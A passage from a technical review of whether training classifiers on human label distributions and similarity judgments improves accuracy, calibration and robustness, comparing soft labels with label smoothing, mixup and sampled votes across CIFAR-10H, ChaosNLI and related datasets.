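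Results on learning from comparisons give another reason to distrust raw totals. n items allow on the order of n³ comparisons, but Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* that if the items have positions in d dimensions, and d is smaller than n, a random sample of about nd comparisons is enough to predict most of the others. *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) showed that about n/α² are enough in any number of dimensions if the two distances in every comparison differ by at least a fraction α. Recovering all the comparisons exactly is harder, and *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (2018) notes that it can require nearly every comparison in the worst case if researchers can't choose which ones to collect.

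For 10,000 photographs in 512 dimensions, nd is about 5 million. Hard labels for ten classes already give 90 million comparisons, so soft labels would add little if only the total mattered. But Alon and colleagues assume that the comparisons are a random sample of those the learner will later have to predict. Comparisons from class labels always involve a class center, so none of the 90 million directly concerns which of two cats looks more like a third.

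A soft label can only describe an image in terms of a fixed list of classes. Two photographs that everyone calls a cat get identical labels, even if one shows a sleeping kitten and the other a hairless adult. CIFAR-10 has no elephant class, so votes on its photographs can't record that something has skin like an elephant's. More annotators would make the label probabilities more precise but wouldn't add this missing information.

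Noise reduces the advantage further. Sucholutsky and colleagues account for it by multiplying the count by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of comparisons that come out the wrong way round. By that rule, the 900 soft-label comparisons would still be worth 180 error-free ones if 80% of them were wrong. This is much too generous, because at 50% the comparisons are coin tosses and contain nothing. The standard formula for a noisy yes-or-no signal, treating the comparisons as independent, values each at

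1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, which puts the break-even point at about 24%. An error rate that high is plausible for the finest distinctions, such as whether two votes for deer out of 51 really mean more than one vote for frog.

### From the training photographs to new ones

Even perfect comparisons among the training photographs put almost no constraint on how the network handles other images. A lookup table that stored a position for each training image could satisfy all 3,420 comparisons in the ten-by-ten example without having a position for an eleventh image. Sucholutsky and colleagues make no assumptions about how images map to representations, so they describe their count as a sort of lower bound. A network with suitable inductive biases, such as stability under small changes to the pixels, can extract more from the same labels.

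The gradient allows a more exact statement. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the class scores for photograph x with respect to the network's weights. A small training step of size η on x changes the scores for another photograph x′ by approximately

−η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ (q − p)

Human votes affect this expression only through p. How the correction carries over to x′ depends on J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, which the architecture and current weights determine. A correction learned from ordinary elephants will therefore tend to carry over to the cat with elephant skin if the network relies on texture, but much less if it relies on outline.

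## What happened when image classifiers were trained on human label distributions?

The claim that human votes improve generalization comes from an experiment by Peterson and colleagues, who trained classifiers on CIFAR-10H and tested them on photographs increasingly unlike the training set. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points, while cross-entropy fell by about a third.

### Eight networks, four test sets

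Peterson and colleagues trained eight image-network architectures from scratch. They split the 10,000 CIFAR-10H photographs into ten parts, trained on nine parts (9,000 photographs) and held out the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been held out once. They trained control networks on the same photographs with the official CIFAR-10 hard labels.

Because CIFAR-10H labels the official test photographs, the team trained on those and tested on the 50,000 official training photographs. The other test sets were further from the training data. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 newer photographs that match the subclasses in CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 supplied 210,000 images of the same ten classes, taken from the much larger ImageNet collection and shrunk to CIFAR-10's image size. For ImageNet-Far, the team chose ImageNet categories that fit the ten classes only loosely, counting ibexes and gazelles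 as deer, and zebras as horses.

| Test set | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (nearest) | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far (furthest) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Human labels gave better results for every architecture on every test set. The runs are not independent, because any two of the ten training sets share 8,000 photographs. Even so, such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

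Human labels raised accuracy by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet-Far, and the team emphasizes that the benefit grows with distance from the training data. But the networks also make far more mistakes on ImageNet-Far, so there is more to correct. Measured as the share of mistakes removed, the benefit gets slightly smaller, from about 6% on CIFAR-10 to about 4% on ImageNet-Far.

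On the shifted test sets, the researchers scored the networks only against official labels, so the gains there show improved accuracy under shift but don't show whether the networks answered as people would.

### Better probabilities, or just less confidence?

The fall in cross-entropy looks much more impressive than the rise in accuracy, partly because the control networks, which were trained on hard labels, had such high cross-entropy. A classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would score ln 10, or about 2.3, on any test set. On ImageNet-Far, the control networks chose the right class about half the time but scored 2.9, which is worse, because they were far too confident when they were wrong.

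Suppose a hard-label network kept all its answers on ImageNet-Far but gave each one a probability of 49.4%, its actual accuracy, and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes. Its cross-entropy would be

−0.494 ln 0.494 − 0.506 ln(0.506/9) ≈ 1.8

The networks trained on human labels got this same score, so lower confidence alone could account for their whole improvement on ImageNet-Far, without any knowledge of which classes people confuse. It is still useful that human labels lowered confidence by about the right amount, because a developer wouldn't normally know the accuracy on new data in advance.

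The same approach fails on CIFAR-10, where a confidence of 83.5% on every photograph gives a cross-entropy of 0.81, worse than either kind of network. To do better, a network has to be more confident about some photographs than others. Peterson and colleagues found that, on held-out photographs, the networks trained on human labels were far less confident than the controls when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Temperature scaling might have closed some of the gap between the two kinds of network, but they didn't test it.

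They also introduced second-best accuracy, which measures how often a network's second choice matches the second most common human answer. If most people call a photograph a cat and the next most common answer is dog, the network's second choice should be dog. Networks trained on human labels did 5% better on average. This is better evidence that they had learned which classes are alike, because lowering a network's confidence doesn't change how it ranks the classes. The measure is noisy, though, because about a third of the photographs have no human second choice and a single stray click can decide it on many others. The team also measured it only on held-out CIFAR-10H photographs, so the result doesn't show that sensible second choices carry over to unfamiliar images.

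### Would simpler soft labels do as well?

A second experiment compared human labels with cheaper kinds of softness. This time Peterson and colleagues first trained the eight networks on the 50,000 official training photographs with hard labels. They then fine-tuned them, which means continuing the training on new data, using 9,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and one of five kinds of label:

- The official hard labels.
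- Mixup, which blends two photographs and their hard labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph gets the label 70% cat, 30% truck.
- Category averages, which give every photograph of a cat the same soft label, the average of the human answers for all cats.
- The human label distribution for each photograph.
- One vote per photograph, drawn afresh from the human answers on each pass through the data.

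The table gives cross-entropy averaged over the eight networks, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning labels | Held-out photographs, against human answers | Held-out photographs, against official labels | CIFAR-10.1, against official labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Official hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Category averages | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
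| Human label distributions | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Sampled votes | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Classifiers trained on human label distributions, or on votes sampled from them, clearly fit people best. The scores in the first column can't fall much below 0.15, the score *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) reports for a perfect copy of the human answers. Subtracting this floor leaves a KL divergence from people of about 0.38 for classifiers trained on official hard labels and 0.16 for those trained on human distributions.

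The middle column shows that, on ordinary photographs, the networks fine-tuned on human distributions scored slightly worse against the official labels than those fine-tuned on hard labels. The team found no loss of accuracy, so the scores were probably worse because these networks were less confident in their correct answers.

On CIFAR-10.1, category averages provided about 85% of the improvement that image-specific distributions gave over hard labels. They did better than image-specific distributions with two architectures, PyramidNet (0.32 against 0.34, where lower is better) and a variant of ResNet (0.46 against 0.48). Category averages don't show which photographs of cats are ambiguous, so most of the benefit on new photographs seems to come from labels that reflect the general resemblance between cats and dogs, or from softening the labels at all. Image-specific answers mattered more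 for matching people's uncertainty, where category averages provided only about 65% of the improvement.

A developer who cares mainly about new photographs could therefore get most of the benefit with about a fiftieth of the votes. One vote on each of the 10,000 photographs would give 1,000 votes per class, enough to estimate a 5% confusion rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

Labels sampled from each image's human votes preserve the image-specific information, and on CIFAR-10.1 they did at least as well as category averages with every architecture. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the extra variation sampling adds to the gradients may discourage overfitting. They didn't try sampling labels from the category averages, so it isn't clear whether the image-specific votes or the sampling made the difference.

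The researchers also combined the predictions of all eight hard-label networks. The combination scored 0.41 against the human answers, better than any one of those networks but worse than every network fine-tuned on image-specific human labels. The comparison did not include label smoothing, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticizes this study and later ones for not testing it systematically.

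### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image's pixels that cause a classifier to misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it.

After this attack, the networks fine-tuned on hard labels were right 21% of the time on average, compared with 25% for those fine-tuned on human labels. Accuracy was higher with human labels for five architectures, lower for two and the same for one. Wide ResNet improved from 24% to 35%, for example, but PyramidNet fell from 22% to 19%. Human labels also reduced average cross-entropy from 5.7 to 2.8, which is still worse than assigning every class a 10% probability.

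A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats such steps many times. It reduced accuracy to 0% in networks trained on hard labels and 1% in those trained on human labels. The loss rose more slowly in the networks trained on human labels, which Peterson and colleagues count as robustness. But these networks were less confident in their wrong answers while still being wrong 99% of the time, which isn't robustness in the sense most users would care about.

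### How soft should the labels be?

Sucholutsky and colleagues trained five architectures on eight sets of labels for the same photographs. These included hard labels, the click-based CIFAR-10H, the slider ratings of CIFAR-10DS and the typicality ratings of CIFAR-10T. CIFAR-10S covers only 1,000 photographs, so they made two versions of it. One filled in the rest with hard labels, and the other used the two highest slider ratings. They also smoothed the hard labels by about 5% and 20% to match the average softness of CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10DS.

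On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, moderately soft labels gave the best cross-entropy. On CINIC-10 and ImageNet-Far, soft labels increasingly outperformed hard ones as the test data became less like the training data. Models trained on the slider labels improved most noticeably relative to the others, even though those labels were the noisiest.

A follow-up test varied how many classes each filled-in label kept from the slider ratings. The table shows cross-entropy.

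| Classes kept | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Keeping two classes in the labels worked best near the training data, and keeping four worked best far from it. Sucholutsky and colleagues think the richer labels contain information that helps on distant data. A simpler explanation is that networks are wrong more often on distant data, so they should be less confident there, and softer labels make them less confident. The results fit both explanations. Labels can also be too soft, since keeping all ten classes gave the worst result on every test set.

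The same study also trained networks on very few photographs, which is where its theory predicted that soft labels would be especially useful.

| Labels | Cross-entropy, 80 photographs per class | Cross-entropy, 8 photographs per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing, 5% | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Label smoothing, 20% | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10S, rest hard | 1.68 | 2.15 |
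| CIFAR-10S, rest from sliders | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10DS | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10T | 2.10 | 2.25 |

I would not read much into the right-hand column, because every score in it is close to the 2.3 of a uniform guess, which means none of the networks had learned much. With 80 photographs per class, CIFAR-10H improved on hard labels by 0.13, and 20% smoothing, which requires no extra labelling, improved on them by 0.09. The advantage of CIFAR-10H also shrank from 0.13 to 0.05 as photographs became scarcer, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Typicality ratings did worse than hard labels in both columns, so training on human judgments can do harm if people are asked the wrong question.

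The researchers also asked people to rate how alike pairs of ambiguous photographs were, and compared those ratings with similarities reconstructed from each set of labels. Softer human labels generally matched the ratings better, up to a point, but smoothing the hard labels didn't improve the match. Smoothing therefore gave about two thirds of CIFAR-10H's advantage at 80 photographs per class without adding information about similarity.

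### Changing only 900 labels

Most CIFAR-10 photographs are easy to classify, so a developer might need human uncertainty for only a few of them. Collins and colleagues tested this by training three architectures on about 7,000 photographs. They kept the official hard labels for 6,100 photographs and varied the labels for the other 900, most of which were ambiguous images. They then tested the networks on 3,000 held-out photographs with CIFAR-10H labels.

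| Labels on the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 2.03 | 0.28 | 15.5 |
| Random | 1.77 | 0.23 | 13.5 |
| Uniform | 1.60 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.20 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10S, about 6 people | 1.37 | 0.20 | 8.9 |

Six people's stated probabilities worked about as well as 51 people's clicks. The human labels gave clearly lower cross-entropy than any artificial labels. But even random labels beat hard labels on these photographs, and uniform labels gave about 60% of the human labels' improvement in cross-entropy and all of their improvement in calibration. Hard labels on ambiguous photographs seem to make a network badly overconfident, and almost anything that reduces that overconfidence helps.

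Training on one randomly chosen person's answer at a time, instead of the average, lowered the cross-entropy to 1.29 for CIFAR-10H and 1.28 for CIFAR-10S. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh later found something similar when they had only five votes per photograph. In all five of their paired runs, training on votes sampled from those five fit the full human distribution better than training on their average.

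People may not need to give exact probabilities. When Collins and colleagues kept only each person's two likeliest classes and weighted them equally, the cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 when they used all the information, a difference well within the margin of error. They estimate that this would cut the time for six people to label a photograph from 192 seconds to 77.

### Small photographs and small gains

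At least one later experiment also found an accuracy gain. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs, ten times for each method. Accuracy was 85.7% with majority labels and 86.9% with soft labels. The 2019 control used official labels instead of majority labels. This difference matters because, as Pavlovic and colleagues point out, collecting many votes can also correct wrong labels, and that alone could raise accuracy.

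Mixup reached 88.2% accuracy in the same experiment without any human votes. But its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for soft labels and 0.07 for majority labels. Mixup is therefore the better choice if only accuracy matters, while human labels are more useful for judging when the network is likely to be wrong.

Adding photographs can also help more than adding votes. In the 2019 study, networks trained on 9,000 photographs with about 460,000 votes in total had a cross-entropy of 0.5 on other CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.16 (lower is better) for networks trained on 50,000 photographs with one hard label each. Extra votes therefore make most sense where new examples are hard to find.

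Almost all of this evidence comes from ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Few experiments have used larger images, or networks pretrained on large collections, which developers now commonly start from. Singh and colleagues used one such network, DINOv2, on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Accuracy was 78.5% with hard labels and 78.1% with soft labels, a difference well within the variation between runs. Soft labels reduced KL divergence from people, from 0.60 to 0.41, and raised the correlation between the network's entropy and people's from 0.35 to 0.49. The researchers kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so the experiment couldn't show whether human labels improve a pretrained network's representation.

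Outside CIFAR-10, Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (*Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, 2022) trained networks on satellite images labeled by several experts and found that using the distribution of their votes improved generalization to unseen images. Suitable data also exist for other kinds of images. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) brings together ten real-world image datasets with several annotations per image, and *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) includes experiments on plant photographs whose annotators often disagreed.

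Researchers who have labels from several people for each image often don't train on the full set. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) had ten people's labels for every image in one of its datasets, but fine-tuned its eight pretrained networks on the majority labels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) used CIFAR-10H only for testing. In medicine, where experts often disagree about images, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) suggests that training on uncertainty might help models match the spread of expert opinion, but adds that "evidence for this is yet to be collected".

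## Is human uncertainty the cause, or would any softer or corrected label do?

In some of the experiments above, even random labels on ambiguous photographs beat hard labels, so human votes may help for reasons that have little to do with human uncertainty. They may help because they are soft, since any target below 100% discourages overconfidence, wherever the numbers come from. They may also correct mistakes, because asking several people about an image can replace a wrong label with a right one. Or they may help because the spread of votes on each image contains information about how ambiguous the image is and what people might mistake it for.

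If softer labels are enough, a developer can use label smoothing, which needs no extra human answers. If the improvement comes from correcting wrong labels, the developer needs only enough votes per image to find the majority answer. Collecting dozens of answers per image and keeping them all makes sense only if human uncertainty itself causes the improvement.

### Correcting the labels

Pavlovic and colleagues used the digits they had asked people to re-label to separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of adding the spread of votes. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST digits and about 33% of the generated ones. The team trained three small networks, six times each, on the original labels, the new majority labels and the human soft labels. The majority labels change only the top answer, while the soft labels keep the majority's top answer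 and add the spread.

The table gives results for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on test digits that annotators disagreed about. The scores compare the network's predictions with the new human labels.

| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST KL divergence | Generated digits, accuracy | Generated digits, KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
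| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Correcting the labels did not improve accuracy on these MNIST digits, while soft labels added about three percentage points. That gain is only about five images in this test set, but it was statistically significant for two of the three networks. On the generated digits, correction and soft labels contributed equally. Correction mattered much more for generated digits that annotators agreed about. It raised LeNet's accuracy on them from 78% to 93%, and soft labels then raised it to 96%.

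Correcting the labels also brought the networks closer to people's uncertainty. It accounts for about 36% of the total fall in KL divergence on the disputed MNIST digits and 62% on the generated ones. Part of the MNIST figure may come from an extra class, "not a digit", that only the new labels included. A network trained without examples of that class would give it almost no probability, which greatly increases KL divergence whenever an annotator chose that class.

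"Correction" is slightly too strong a word here. An MNIST label records the digit the writer meant, so a badly written 7 is still a 7, even if most readers see a 1. The generated digits had no writer, and their original labels came from another network. On the disputed generated digits, LeNet scored 88% when Pavlovic and colleagues trained and tested it on that network's labels, but 56% when they tested the same model on people's labels. Which training method looked best depended on the choice of test labels.

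Correcting wrong labels probably explains little of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10H. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with majority labels that had the same top answers, and the soft labels still improved accuracy about as much as in the 2019 experiment.

### Steadier confidence

Pavlovic and colleagues also found that networks trained on human soft labels varied less from one random seed to the next. On the disputed generated digits, LeNet's average confidence was 0.73 (standard deviation 0.03) when trained on majority labels and 0.61 (standard deviation 0.005) when trained on soft labels. Four other networks trained on CIFAR-10S showed a similar pattern.

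This stability in confidence doesn't always extend to accuracy. LeNet's accuracy on the disputed generated digits had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points with majority labels and 2.2 with soft labels. Developers therefore have more reason to use soft labels for repeatable probabilities than for repeatable answers.

The confidence of networks trained on human soft labels also followed people's doubts more closely. For each generated digit, the researchers calculated the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" at least once, and correlated it with the confidence of a network with two hidden layers. The correlation was −0.72 with human soft labels (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with labels from another network. The researchers tracked confidence over the last five passes of training, so the strongest correlation may be partly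 due to the network having fitted the labels it was given.

### Softness without human votes

The original labels of the generated digits were also soft, since they were another network's output probabilities. But LeNet ended up further from people after training on them than after training on hard majority labels (1.61 against 0.91), so a soft label can do worse than a hard one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softness, because a third of the original labels also had a different top answer from people's.

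Label smoothing is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the top answer. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh included both label smoothing and sampled votes in their CIFAR-10H experiment. The last column is the correlation between the network's entropy and people's on held-out photographs. It is high if the network is unsure about the same photographs as people.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy against human answers | Entropy correlation |
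| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 85.7% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Votes sampled afresh on each pass | 87.0% | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Softness explains much of the improvement in cross-entropy. Smoothing gave about 47% of the improvement that human soft labels gave over majority labels, and mixup gave about 80%, although neither used the spread of votes. On squared error, mixup did as well as human labels (0.150 against 0.155, where lower is better).

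Human labels raised the entropy correlation from 0.29 to 0.39, while smoothing and mixup both lowered it. Smoothing gives every photograph a target with the same entropy, so the targets carry no information about which photographs are ambiguous. Sampled votes did as well as soft labels even though each target was hard, as their equal average gradients would suggest.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh may have chosen the wrong amount of smoothing. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* addresses this possibility by testing five strengths, from 5% to 50%. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The study fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on 2,179 of the pairs. The hard labels were the majority answers of the same 100 people, so label correction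 can't explain the differences in results.

The entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, compared with 0.49 for hard labels and 0.64 for human soft labels. The study divided the test pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed. The KL divergences below show why no single strength of smoothing is enough.

| Training labels | Least disagreement | Middle group | Most disagreement |
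| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 30% smoothing | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% smoothing | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Human soft labels | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Heavy smoothing fits the most disputed pairs slightly better than human labels do, but it makes the model far too unsure about the clear ones. Lighter smoothing is mediocre on all pairs. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because it also applies one number to every example. In the study, applying it after smoothing lowered the best KL divergence to 0.16, but the entropy correlation was still only 0.49.

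Part of the advantage of human labels could be circular, because the model is trained and tested on votes from the same people. To check this, the study trained the model on 80 people's answers and tested it on the other 20 people's. Human soft labels still did better, with an entropy correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.42 for the best smoothing. Both figures are lower than before, as we would expect when only 20 votes define the target.

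### Shuffling the votes

Another test of whether the votes on each photograph matter is to give them to the wrong photographs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh randomly reassigned the CIFAR-10H vote distributions among the training photographs, then trained a network on votes sampled from them. The shuffling kept the overall amount of disagreement the same. Accuracy fell to 12%, and cross-entropy rose to 2.30, the score of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

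This is a weak test of the third explanation because the researchers shuffled the votes across all ten classes. A photograph of a cat was as likely to get the votes from a photograph of a truck as those from another photograph of a cat, and about 90% of photographs would have ended up with votes from a different class. Hard labels shuffled in the same way would also have reduced the network to guessing, so the collapse shows only that a network can't learn to recognize cats from labels that are unrelated to the pictures.

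A stronger control would shuffle votes only within each class. A clear photograph of a cat might then get the votes for a blurry one, but most of those votes would still be for "cat". The labels would keep the class, the softness and the usual confusions between classes, and lose only the link between a particular photograph and its ambiguity. The category averages from the 2019 study, which come closest to this, gave most of the benefit on new photographs but less of the improvement in matching people.

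### How many votes does the effect need?

If softness and the spread of votes have separate effects, they should need different numbers of votes. The ChaosNLI study tested this by training on random subsets of the 100 votes for each pair. Training on all 100 votes improved results over hard labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved.

| Votes per pair | Share of KL improvement | Share of entropy-correlation improvement |
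| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mainly on the probability of the most common answer, which a few votes can estimate fairly well. Ranking the pairs by ambiguity also requires good estimates of the less common answers, so it needs 20 to 50 votes. Smoothing can partly improve KL divergence, the measure that needs the fewest votes, without extra votes, but it can't improve the ranking. These vote counts are for three possible answers and could be quite different for ten.

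On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated panels of 5, 10, 25 and 50 people by drawing votes from each photograph's full vote distribution. With five votes, training on soft labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.59, and training on sampled votes gave 0.56. Both results are better than the 0.73 from majority labels based on all the votes. Neither is better than the 0.55 from mixup, which needs only one label per photograph. The comparison is rough, because the five-vote figures average five runs and the others average ten. Still, a developer who can collect only five votes per photograph should try mixup first, unless the goal is to learn which photographs are ambiguous.

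The advantage of sampled votes over soft labels also appeared with the larger panels and when the researchers cycled through the votes in either of two fixed orders. It appeared in all 12 comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Drawing new votes less often removed much of the benefit over majority labels. When the researchers drew each vote from the full distributions and kept it for 50 passes through the data instead of one, cross-entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Training lasted 200 passes, so the network saw at most four votes per photograph.

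### Does any of this raise accuracy on text?

Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on the politeness ratings (from a dataset called POPQUORN), the harder part of CIFAR-10H, and ChaosNLI. In all three experiments, they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Fall in KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
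| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H, harder part | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

The paper reports that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but the results for the individual datasets average about 20%. Accuracy rose significantly only on ChaosNLI. Correction can't explain the results, because both kinds of label came from the same votes. Softness could explain the lower KL divergence, since Singh and colleagues didn't test label smoothing. Their better evidence that human uncertainty is the cause is that entropy correlation rose on all three datasets (from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI). Label smoothing produced no such rise in the experiments above.

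The accuracy gain on ChaosNLI seems to depend on the model. In the study that tested five strengths of smoothing, human soft labels raised DeBERTa's accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.8%, which was not statistically significant. The accuracy of another language model, RoBERTa, rose from 74.7% to 78.4% with human soft labels, but only to 75.2% with the best smoothing. So when accuracy rises on this dataset, softness alone is probably not the reason.

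Soft labels can also lower classification scores. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, asked three people to choose up to three of eight emotions for each of 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The researchers then trained the language model BERT to predict each emotion separately. Their hard labels marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it, while their soft labels gave the share of annotators who had.

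They scored the yes-or-no predictions with macro-F1, which is higher when a model finds the emotions that are present without adding false ones, and which counts all eight emotions equally. Macro-F1 fell from 0.616 with hard labels to 0.589 with soft labels, while cross-entropy against the vote shares improved from 0.68 to 0.58. Weighting each vote by how intense the annotator thought the emotion was recovered about two thirds of the lost F1.

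These figures come from a single training run, so the difference in F1 could be chance. The vote shares were also crude, because one annotator labeled only 184 of the sentences, which left most soft labels based on at most two people's answers. The hard labels weren't majority votes, either. If one of two annotators saw joy in a sentence, the hard label was yes and the soft label was 0.5. The soft-label model did best when the researchers counted any emotion with a probability above 10% as present, as we would expect if finding emotions that only one person saw raises the score.

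The two sets of labels differ in more than one way, so the result gives little evidence about the effects of softness, correction or the spread of votes. It does show that a model can fit people's disagreement better and still give worse yes-or-no answers. Someone who needs a model to list every emotion that any reader might see may do better to train it on such lists.

### Unfamiliar images

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested their networks on images from two unfamiliar datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (which has different object classes from CIFAR-10). None of CIFAR-10's ten classes is right for a house number, so they tested detection rather than classification, checking whether a score calculated from the network's output, such as its entropy, could separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

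Training on sampled votes worked slightly better than training on soft labels on five of six scores for detecting unfamiliar images from SVHN. One score ranked a CIFAR-100 image as less familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph 81.9% of the time with sampled votes and 81.0% with soft labels, where guessing would give 50%. But both networks learned from the same human votes. Without a network trained on majority labels, the comparison can't show whether human uncertainty helps a network detect unfamiliar images.

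None of these newer studies measured whether the spread of votes improves accuracy under distribution shift. Their test examples came from the same datasets as their training examples, except for the house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, which the networks didn't have to classify. The claim that human uncertainty itself improves generalization to shifted data still depends on Peterson and colleagues' experiments, which didn't test any other kind of soft label on the most distant images.

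## How are human similarity judgments trained into a network, and what changes?

Soft labels only relate a picture to a fixed list of classes, but people can judge the similarity of any two pictures, even of things they can't name. Each judgment gives some evidence about where the pictures should lie in a network's representation.

Ordinary training does not determine much of how a network arranges images by similarity. To sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes, a network only has to keep the classes separable. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that nothing in this objective directly puts tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons. The arrangement can matter when the network later has to learn a new class from few examples. If it places lizards near plants because both are often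 green, one photograph of a lizard is a poor example for learning the class "animal".

### Three pictures and one choice

In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the truck from a cat, an elephant and a truck has also judged the cat and the elephant to be the most similar pair. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected 4.70 million of these judgments from 12,340 people. They used one photograph of each of 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS database.

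Those objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three, and the judgments cover only about 0.4% of them, but that is enough to predict many of the rest. Hebart and colleagues fitted a model that describes each object with 66 numbers, for properties such as being colorful or related to animals. It correctly predicted 64% of the choices it had not been fitted to. Guessing would get 33% right, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 68%, known as the noise ceiling.

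When people saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they gave the same answer 86% of the time, whereas different people agreed with one another 68% of the time. Some people may have remembered their first answer, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. A single set of similarities for everyone has to average over those differences.

To train on these choices, researchers convert similarities into probabilities. The usual measure of similarity here is the dot product of two pictures' vectors, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If S(i, j) is the similarity of pictures i and j, the probability that they are the most similar pair in a triplet with k is

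q(i, j) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

The table works this out for three invented similarities.

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Similarity | exp S | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and elephant | Truck | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| Elephant and truck | Cat | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Cat and truck | Elephant | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

This is the same formula that turns class scores into probabilities, with pairs in place of classes. If a person picks the truck, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41, and training raises the similarity of the cat and the elephant while lowering the other two. If the person picks the cat instead, the loss is 1.41. Adding the same amount to all three similarities leaves the loss unchanged, so the judgments only constrain how alike the pairs are relative to each other.

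### Reshaping a representation without wrecking it

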